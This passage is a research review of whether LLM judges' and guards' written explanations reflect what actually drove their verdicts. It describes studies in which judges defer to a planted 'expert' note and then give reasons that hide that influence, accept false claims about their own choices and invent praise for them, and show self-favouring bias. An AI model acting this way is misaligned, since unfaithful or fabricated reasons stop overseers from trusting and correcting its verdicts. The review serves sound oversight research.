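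A model can also mention a user's preference and then argue for it without saying that the preference is the reason. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings, for example on a political question, before asking for a position. They counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models stated such a decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when the same text arrived through a software tool, such as an email search. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

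The choice of scorer can also affect the results. Gema and colleagues had two different models score every text and found the same main patterns with both, but one scorer counted more stated decisions than the other for every model tested. This is another reason not to compare acknowledgment rates from different papers too closely.

### Whether the signal is vanishing

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes a more basic objection to planted cues, which it calls the "vanishing signal problem". The test can catch an omission only when a model follows the cue, and the paper argues that models do this less and less as they improve. Eventually there would be no flipped verdicts left to examine, and the test couldn't show whether the reasons are faithful. As evidence, the paper quotes Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations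 for the faithfulness of reasoning. The paper proposes using simulatability gain instead, because that measure doesn't depend on misleading the model. However, the paper doesn't measure how often current models still follow cues.

The objection has some support. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the logic of online comments, and found that labels giving a comment's source swayed the people more. But being less biased than people does not make the models close to unbiased.

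Studies of judges released in 2026 found that planted cues had large effects. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher when a set was labelled as the judge's own selection than when it was labelled as another language model's, regardless of which model had really chosen it. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's.

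Planted cues can sway even judges that are able to check the facts themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, that decide whether another AI system has completed a task and can run code, query databases and open files to find out. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict without a cue, then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned for Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. It also removed more than half of the cases in which the note had corrected a wrong verdict.

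In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) used a subtler cue. They took pairs of answers with the same content and added source titles and citation markers to one of them, so the right verdict was a tie. On general knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Firm instructions can remove this preference. On another set of closely matched pairs, in which the answer with citations was slightly vaguer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer 50.5% of the time without such instructions and never with them.

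Planted cues could therefore still change the verdicts of judges in early 2026, though newer models have since replaced those judges. The objection is right that researchers can't learn anything about a judge's explanations from a cue it ignores, and a developer could train or instruct a judge to ignore the cues that researchers like to use. But researchers can still study a weak effect by testing more pairs. If a label changed only 2% of verdicts, 1,000 pairs would give an overseer about 20 flipped verdicts with reasons to read. These would probably be close calls, however, and a judge's explanations of close calls may not be typical.

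Marioriyad and colleagues found that most of their judges almost never mentioned the planted cue. Zhao and colleagues also asked for the verdict first and a short reason second, but when their judges chose the answer with citations, close to 100% of the reasons contained words about sources or citations, often calling the answer better supported or easier to verify. The keyword count can't separate reasons that credit the citations from reasons that only note them. Still, an overseer who read these reasons could learn what had probably influenced the judge, and could check that the citations added no support. One plausible explanation for the difference is that citations sound like a respectable reason to prefer an answer, unlike the author's age.

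In Brown and colleagues' study, the judges' explanations sometimes disclosed the influence of a planted cue and sometimes left it out. When Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 went wrong, they had usually found the right answer and then overridden it. In one case the judge confirmed that a database contained all 200 required customer records, but failed the work anyway, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." An overseer who read that explanation would know exactly what to fix. In another case, the judge found that a set of three short editing commands met every requirement. While still investigating, it speculated that the earlier reviewer must have objected to two of the commands as trivial. In its final reasons, it marked the work down because those two commands were not "meaningful", which the task had never required. An overseer who read only the final reasons could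 easily take this for the judge's own opinion.

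## Experiments that swap a reviewer's choice

Researchers can also change the verdict itself, instead of planting a cue that may influence it. They let a person choose between two options, present the rejected option as the chosen one, and ask for reasons. Often the person doesn't notice the switch and explains the swapped choice anyway, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Those reasons cannot describe how the person reached that choice, because the person had chosen the other option.

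### Reasons that miss the cause

The method builds on an older finding about ordinary choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a store which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked directly.

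In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to do tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

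Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead to it, not by observing their own thinking. These explanations will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is not. This would also fit the LLM judges that freely mentioned citations but left out dates. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often everyday explanations are wrong.

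*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stockings study asked people about the causes of their decision, which introspection isn't supposed to reveal. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an overseer, who wants to know the causes.

### A card trick and a changing survey

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the swap with a card trick. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to give the participant the rejected face.

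Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when those they reported afterwards are included. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

Independent raters found that the reasons for swapped choices did not differ from those for genuine choices in emotion, detail or certainty, and the two sets were about equally long. Some reasons for swapped choices were certainly invented, such as dark hair when the woman originally chosen was blond. Others certainly came from the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many would have suited either face.

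People might miss a swap because they care too little about strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale. A slip of paper carrying some of the statements then stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a reversed version underneath, in which "forbidden" had become "permitted". The ratings did not change, so those beside reversed statements now expressed the opposite opinion. Participants then read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explained their ratings.

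Participants corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed controversies on the spot, usually assuming they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They caught more reversals when their opinions were stronger, but still accepted 31% of reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

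A swap can also change what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them the same pairs again. People stuck with their original choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. The reasons someone gives for a swapped verdict may therefore be a better guide to their next verdict than to their original one.

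### Swapped choices among AI annotators

Developers train reward models on many thousands of comparisons in which a person picks the better of two chatbot answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing this work would notice if the answer they chose was swapped for the one they rejected. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each 20 pairs of answers. After some of the choices, he showed participants a single answer on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. For each participant, he showed the rejected answer four times.

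Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu also had language models sort the justifications by the answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

| Type of justification | Number | What the participant wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 | That the answer shown was not the one selected |
| Recalled | 69 | Reasons that fit the original choice |
| Accepted | 42 | Reasons that fit the swapped answer |
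| Generic | 71 | Praise that would fit either answer |

One participant, for example, chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" may come from the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant accepted it and praised this claim as "specific and accurate information". An overseer can't tell from a generic justification, such as "Good response. I like it", which answer the person preferred.

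The recalled justifications are the most informative. One participant praised the extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the answer they had originally chosen. People who wrote such reasons still remembered something about their choice, and some may have written from memory without reading the page closely. They didn't report the swap, but they didn't invent reasons for the swapped-in answer either. Their reasons still don't prove what caused the choice, because someone who picked an answer for being on the right could also remember its detail about Columbus.

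The 9% detection rate is less certain than it looks. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps missed, but this treats the 200 swaps as independent. All 18 detections came from 11 of the 50 participants, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional annotation software often keeps both in view, which would make a swap easier to spot.

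Participants may also have had weak preferences to begin with, which would leave them little to defend when the answers were swapped. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, close to chance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotators' answers reflect no real preference. When they removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset about harm, the majority label changed for 18.6% of prompts.

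### Whether people really fail to notice

Participants in these experiments have good reason to trust what they see, because survey forms don't normally change after someone fills them in. A person who sees an altered answer can sensibly conclude that they ticked the wrong box. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that people corrected 12% of altered political answers in a study that used a magic trick, but 41% in a second study whose procedure was less like one. The paper suggests that the second kind of alteration was easier to suspect, although the studies also differed in other ways. Wu found a low detection rate on an ordinary web page, which shows that alterations can go unnoticed without a magic trick.

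Some people notice a swap but don't mention it at the time. In Wu's experiment, nine participants who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) studied this directly by asking 41 people to choose between photographs on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. They also identified more than four in five of the unreported swaps, with few false alarms, after the experimenters revealed the trick. Their pupils also widened during unreported swaps, which suggests that they had registered many of them at the time.

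Most of the participants who had reported nothing said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One responded to the first two swaps by saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for the picture anyway. Swaps were easier to notice in this experiment than in most, because there were eight of them and each picture was shown for five seconds before participants spoke. The results still cast serious doubt on the idea that people are usually blind to their own choices. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, likewise found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't detected the change.

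Whether a reviewer secretly noticed the swap matters less to an overseer who has only the written record. The overseer sees a verdict and a plausible reason for it whether the reviewer was fooled or politely played along. In Wu's experiment, the justifications for unnoticed swaps matched genuine ones in length and writing time. If a swapped verdict is as likely as a genuine one to come with a fluent justification, then fluency is no evidence that the verdict was the reviewer's own.

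Ordinary justifications may still be true despite these results. Johansson and colleagues considered a "radical reading", on which invention is the norm and researchers have to argue for the truth of any particular report. But a swap removes the connection to a real choice that could make an ordinary reason true. A reviewer who explains a genuine choice can remember what she liked about the answer, and the recalled justifications suggest that people do use such memories. If a cashier accepts a forged banknote after a quick glance, the glance is a poor test, but most of the notes in the till may still be real.

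### LLM judges told they chose the other answer

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers, choosing one from each pair and giving its reasons. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

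In a pilot experiment, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions. In the remaining case, it had first chosen response B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user told it that it had chosen A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant". An overseer who read only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the model had preferred B.

These judges had an easier task than the human participants. A person can no longer see their click, but a judge's first reply stays in the text it processes, so the judge can catch the false attribution by reading what it wrote. Catching it shows that the judge can use the transcript, but doesn't show that it has any insight into how it chose. A separate problem is that even judges that corrected a calm misattribution usually gave in when the user openly argued for the other answer.

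To find out how much the written reasons helped, Wu repeated the test with a first reply that contained only the label of the chosen answer. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 judges, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one judge, and six still caught nearly every false attribution. The abstract's claim that removing earlier reasoning makes blindness surge "from near-zero to over 50%" therefore describes DeepSeek-R1, not LLM judges in general.

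Wu takes the difference as a sign that some judges only check the user's statement against their earlier text, while others go back to the answers. Alternatively, a judge with only a letter to rely on may be more likely to assume that the user has relabelled the answers. Wu also reports that judges were more likely to accept a false attribution when their original preference was weak. However, he counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, which doesn't directly measure how firmly the judge held it.

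A closer match to the card trick is to change the model's own words. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) did this with 19 open-weight models as they answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "rowboat", and the model had to continue from there. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted, although all 19 models became less certain about the words that followed.

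When models did comment on the odd word, they usually gave an innocent and false explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One apologized for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" The test is much stranger than a swapped verdict, and most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. But the test shows that a model can take responsibility for words it didn't choose and make up a reason for them.

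### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Labels can also get swapped by accident. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset for training chatbots. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

To measure the damage from such errors, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. He used two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. The models learn a score r for each answer, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

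P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose people prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons scores A higher by ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. If a fault swaps 20% of the labels at random, A wins only 68% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the difference shrinks to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The model still ranks A first. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, counts only how often the model ranks the preferred answer first, so it doesn't detect the smaller difference.

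Wu had to swap about 16% of the labels to halve the smaller model's average score difference, and 33% to halve the larger model's. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points, but it ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Out of 1,000 pairs, roughly 125 right rankings became wrong and 80 wrong ones became right, and the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two.

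Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. Picking helped less as he swapped more labels, and at 50% it did not help at all. The corrupted models still gave their picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, as happens when any scorer takes the maximum of a larger set. Measuring accuracy would have revealed the damage at 50%, where accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of chance, but it hides the moderate damage at lower rates.

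The damage also depends on which labels change. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the smaller model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the largest. Reviewers may also be least likely to notice a swap on close calls, since Hall and colleagues found that people corrected reversals of strong opinions more often.

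Statistical tests detected even 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or one known to be clean, which developers seldom have. Written reasons might provide another check if someone compares them with both answers. Suppose a fault swaps 20 of 1,000 labels. In Wu's human experiment, 87 of 200 justifications objected to the swap or described the original choice. At that rate, a checker would find about 9 of the 20 swaps. If the checker also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound labels, about 15% of the flagged labels would be real swaps, compared with 2% of all labels. The 5% is a guess, because Wu sorted justifications by content only for swapped choices.

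## Counterfactual tests of explanations

A planted cue tests an explanation against one influence, which the experimenter picks because it shouldn't affect the verdict. Most verdicts depend on the ordinary content of an input, and an overseer also wants to know whether explanations describe that dependence correctly. To test this, researchers run the system on an input and on a slightly changed version of it, called a counterfactual. They then compare the two verdicts and check whether the explanation fits the result.

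### Inserting a word

Suppose a guard labels the question "How do I dispose of old paint?" as safe. An experimenter changes it to "How do I secretly dispose of old paint?", and the guard now labels it unsafe and explains that paint can poison rivers. Nothing else changed, so adding "secretly" changed the verdict, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

Atanasova and colleagues turned this idea into the Counterfactual Test in 2023. Software inserts random adjectives and adverbs into many inputs, runs the system again each time, and picks out the insertions that changed the verdict. The score is the share of those cases in which the new explanation contains the inserted word. The invented results below cover 1,000 insertions.

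| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Verdict unchanged | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All insertions | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The explanations mention 30 of the 50 words that changed a verdict, so the system scores 0.60. The test is easy to cheat because it leaves out the other 950 insertions. A guard that repeats the whole message as its explanation for each label will mention all 50 decisive words and score 1.0, although the reader learns nothing from its explanations.

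Siegel and colleagues define this weakness formally. They call a metric "α-gameable" if a model can score α even when the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of the words that change its verdicts. They prove that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable using a hypothetical model that picks its verdicts at random and repeats the input as its explanation.

Their 2024 paper had already proposed a remedy, the Correlational Counterfactual Test. It uses all 1,000 insertions and measures the correlation between whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 or 0) and how far the insertion moved the model's probabilities, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the probability moved from one verdict to another). Counting only flipped verdicts would include an insertion that moves "unsafe" from 49% to 51%, which hardly matters, and miss one that moves it from 1% to 49%, which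 matters a great deal. However, the companies that sell access to models don't always reveal these probabilities.

The newer phi-CCT does without them. It replaces the size of the movement with a simple 1 or 0 for whether the verdict changed. The correlation then follows from the four counts in the middle of the table:

phi-CCT = (30 × 760 − 20 × 190) / √(50 × 950 × 220 × 780) ≈ 0.21

A phi-CCT score of 1 means that explanations mention a word exactly when it changed the verdict, and 0 means that mentions are unrelated to changes. If explanations mentioned a random 60% of the inserted words, their Counterfactual Test score would still be 0.60, but their phi-CCT score would be close to zero. Phi-CCT is undefined for a system that repeats every input in full, because the mentions never vary. Across the models and prompts that Siegel and colleagues tried, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance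 in the version with probabilities, and the original Counterfactual Test accounted for 9%.

Correlation also has a drawback, because the score depends on how often the inserted words change verdicts. The explanations in the table mention 60% of decisive words and 20% of the others. With those percentages, phi-CCT would be 0.41 if half of all insertions changed the verdict, and 0.12 if 1.4% did. A large Qwen model had that 1.4% rate on one of the study's three tasks.

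When changes are this rare, unnecessary mentions lower the correlation more than omissions do. Suppose a developer asks the guard for shorter explanations, and the new ones mention 15 of the 50 decisive words and 19 of the other 950. The phi-CCT rises from 0.21 to 0.34, although the explanations now leave out 35 decisive words instead of 20. Siegel and colleagues saw the same effect in the large Qwen model, which appeared more faithful on both correlational tests when they asked it to be concise.

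Their other new metric, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a detector of decisive words, with a hit rate (the share of decisive words it mentions) and a false alarm rate (the share of other words it mentions). The experimenter asks the model for explanations of several lengths and plots the two rates for each length, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical. She adds the corners (0, 0), for a system that never mentions anything, and (1, 1), for one that mentions everything, then draws the outermost line through the points. F-AUROC is the area under that line.

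For the guard, the normal explanations give the point (0.20, 0.60) and the short ones give (0.02, 0.30), so the area is about 0.72. A perfect detector would score 1, and a system that repeats the input would score 0.5, the minimum. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so the score doesn't depend on how rare the changes are. A model also scores higher if it can give either a brief, selective explanation or a long, thorough one on request.

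### Results from 75 models

Siegel and colleagues applied these tests to 75 models from 13 families, including small proprietary ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The models had to say how two sentences relate, answer multiple-choice common-sense questions, and spot which of two sentences defies common sense. For each task they used 20,000 insertions. Random insertions usually produce strange sentences, so the researchers had a language model rate how natural each one sounded and kept only the top 5%.

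In one example, Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and had to say whether this implies that the man is outdoors. It gave "neutral" a 99.8% probability, explaining that he might be sweeping indoors. After the software changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave "yes" a 93.8% probability and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The word "greyish" seems irrelevant to the question, and a reader of the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that it had changed the answer.

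Larger models were more faithful than smaller ones from the same family, and scores on every metric rose with task accuracy. The trend also appears when the answer comes before the explanation. In that format, larger Qwen 2.5 models mentioned more of the decisive words at the same rate of false alarms, so their advantage didn't come simply from writing more.

The study's tests have limits that matter when applying them to a guard. The software inserts single adjectives and adverbs, and it cannot detect a factor that duplicates another. If a message already contains one clear threat, adding a second will leave the verdict at "unsafe", even if the guard would have relied on the second threat had it appeared alone. The researchers scored explanations by matching text, which misses synonyms and counts "the colour of the building is irrelevant, greyish or not" as a mention. They tried using language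 models as scorers, but early results suggested this would introduce other errors.

A flipped verdict may not be based on the inserted word. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, note that an insertion can shift a model's attention to a different part of the input, which then decides the verdict. "Greyish" might have worked this way, by leading the model to represent the building as seen from outside. An explanation that cited the sweeping would then be closer to the truth than the test suggests, though it would still not show how easily the verdict could change.

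A harder problem is that a model can score well by luck. Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, imitated the human-written explanations in their prompts and did about as well as instruction-tuned models. Siegel and colleagues suggest that if a task has one natural solution and the model is good at it, a human-sounding explanation will tend to be correct even if the model isn't reporting on its own process. A guard's explanations could pass on ordinary messages but fail where the guard relies on something a person would object to, such as the writer's dialect. The average score may hide these failures, which are the ones an overseer most needs to find.

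### Predicting the next verdict

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone to predict what the system will do next. An observer sees an input and the system's verdict, then a slightly different input, and predicts the verdict on that one. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

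An observer who is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 points, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the model Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised observers' accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. That is 10.26 of a possible 28.82 points, a normalized gain of 35.6%, so the explanations removed a little over a third of the observers' errors. A negative gain would mean that the explanations caused more errors than they prevented.

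The paper tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, or choose which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Except in the driving dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from real datasets and differed in at most two details, which avoids the odd sentences that word insertion produces. Four of the five language models used as observers were also among the 18 tested.

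One pair of cases shows how an explanation can help observers predict a model's next verdict. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new saleswoman would leave her company soon. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior post given her age and degree. In the second case, the woman had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet did not. All five observers predicted both models' second verdicts correctly from each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

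Every model's explanations helped on average. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model, and was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Explanations helped less when the second case differed from the first in more details, so an explanation of one verdict mainly helps predict verdicts in similar cases. Random variation in the models' verdicts accounted for only some of the remaining errors. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a normalized gain of 77.8%, more than twice what the explanations provided.

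Explanations can help observers predict a model's verdicts even when those verdicts are often wrong. On the six datasets with known answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct in only 55.6% of cases, little better than a coin toss, yet its explanations produced a normalized gain of 33.8%. In the proprietary models, explanations given with high stated confidence improved observers' predictions more than those given with medium confidence, but across all 18 models the high-confidence answers were no more often correct. An overseer could therefore use these explanations to predict a system's verdicts and still have little idea which ones to overturn.

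### Misleading explanations and moral dilemmas

Some explanations did harm that the averages don't show. The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted the wrong verdict after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The explanations didn't cause all of these failures, because in some cases the observers would have been wrong anyway.

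In one driving dilemma, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Opus cited a principle of not actively harming people, and GPT-5.2 said that a car should generally keep to its path. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve. The verdicts fit a preference for saving women, which neither explanation mentioned.

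The dilemmas produced the weakest results, with an average normalized gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. For all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, the explanations made predictions worse. Those from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model increased the observers' errors by about 30%. Content moderation probably resembles the dilemmas more than the medical cases, because it involves contested values that developers train models to discuss in approved ways. An overseer shouldn't assume that a guard's explanations would be as useful as those about diabetes.

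When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made highly misleading explanations more likely, but changing race, sex or age did not. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her occupation. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced manager who was otherwise identical, though its original explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

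### Whose explanation helps

An explanation might help simply by making the observer less likely to predict that a verdict will change. Without explanations, the observers predicted too many changes. When a verdict had stayed the same, one of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them. Any sensible argument for the original verdict might have had that effect, whether or not it described the model's reasons.

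*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belongs to a different family. The table shows the normalized gain from each kind of explanation, averaged over the three largest or strongest models in each family. The last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage (points) |
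|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped observers more than another model's did. The paper takes this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, a claim that introspection experiments test more directly. But the advantage was small, since another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of what observers learned was therefore a sensible case for the verdict that an outsider could also have written. An overseer whose guard writes only labels might get much of the benefit by asking a different model to explain them.

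These results are limited evidence about explanations given after a decision, because the researchers randomized whether the answer or the explanation came first. When the explanation came first, it may have shaped the answer. Even when the answer came first, every model family except Gemma 3 could reason privately before writing anything. The appendices break the results down by model, dataset, observer, confidence and amount of reasoning, but not by order, so an average normalized gain of 35% could come from 35% in both orders, or from 50% with the explanation first and 20% with the answer first.

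Two of the paper's checks bear more directly on explanations given after a decision. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's own explanations still beat another model's by 8.9 points, and Sonnet 4.5's did so by 3.4, though these runs also mixed the two orders. The researchers also found that observers predicted better from the Qwen 3 models' explanations, which averaged 135 words, than from the private reasoning that preceded them, which averaged 722. An overseer who reads only the answer and its explanation can miss a cue they don't mention, as experiments with planted hints found, but can still predict the next verdict better than someone with the full reasoning.

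### Explanations written on request, after the answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested reasoning written before an answer separately from explanations written after it. Three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, reasoned step by step before answering yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models also wrote post-hoc explanations when prompted to justify, without changing, an answer they had already given. Two language models, one weaker and one stronger, then predicted the three models' answers to follow-up questions.

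Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker observer's accuracy by 31.5 points on average, compared with 30.2 for step-by-step reasoning, and the stronger observer's by 15.6 points, compared with 14.9. These differences are too small to favour either kind, but the results suggest that an explanation can lose little of its value for prediction when the model writes it after committing to an answer.

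The size of the gains calls for some caution. Before seeing any explanation, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of yes-or-no question, so the observers could apparently decline to guess. If so, an explanation could raise accuracy partly by making an observer more willing to answer. The observers also tended to assume the model would repeat its first answer, and explanations weakened this tendency, especially when the first answer had been wrong.

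People gained much less. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 63.4% of the time with its explanations and 61.4% without them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous occupations. The comparison seemed to imply something about police officers but didn't settle how the model would answer. How well readers feel they understand a system is evidently a poor measure of how well they can predict it.

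The effect of explanations also depended on the follow-up questions. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by 6 points on questions with added background facts, but lowered it by 2 points on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. One of the language models matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so language models are doubtful substitutes for people in these tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has the same limitation because all its observers were language models.

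### Edits that the system writes itself

An overseer can also ask the system for a counterfactual. After the guard labels a message "unsafe", she asks for the smallest edit that would change the label to "safe", then submits the edited message as a new case. If the label changes, the guard correctly identified at least one edit that changes its verdict. The test needs no observer and no list of words to insert.

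Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. It then made a minimal edit to the text, intended to reverse its label, and classified the edited version.

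The share of edits that reversed the label ranged from 3.0% for the smallest Llama model to 96.5% for one with 8 billion parameters, both on film reviews. The share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The two largest models succeeded between 82% and 94% of the time when they wrote the edit in a fresh conversation. Keeping the original question and answer in the conversation gave the best result in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

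The researchers also asked each model to list the words that had caused its label and then change only some of them. They report that this lowered the success rate, but compared with the basic prompt, it raised the rate in 11 of the 20 combinations and lowered it in nine. It usually produced smaller edits, and more of the changes fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. These edits would look better to an overseer but were not consistently better at reversing the label.

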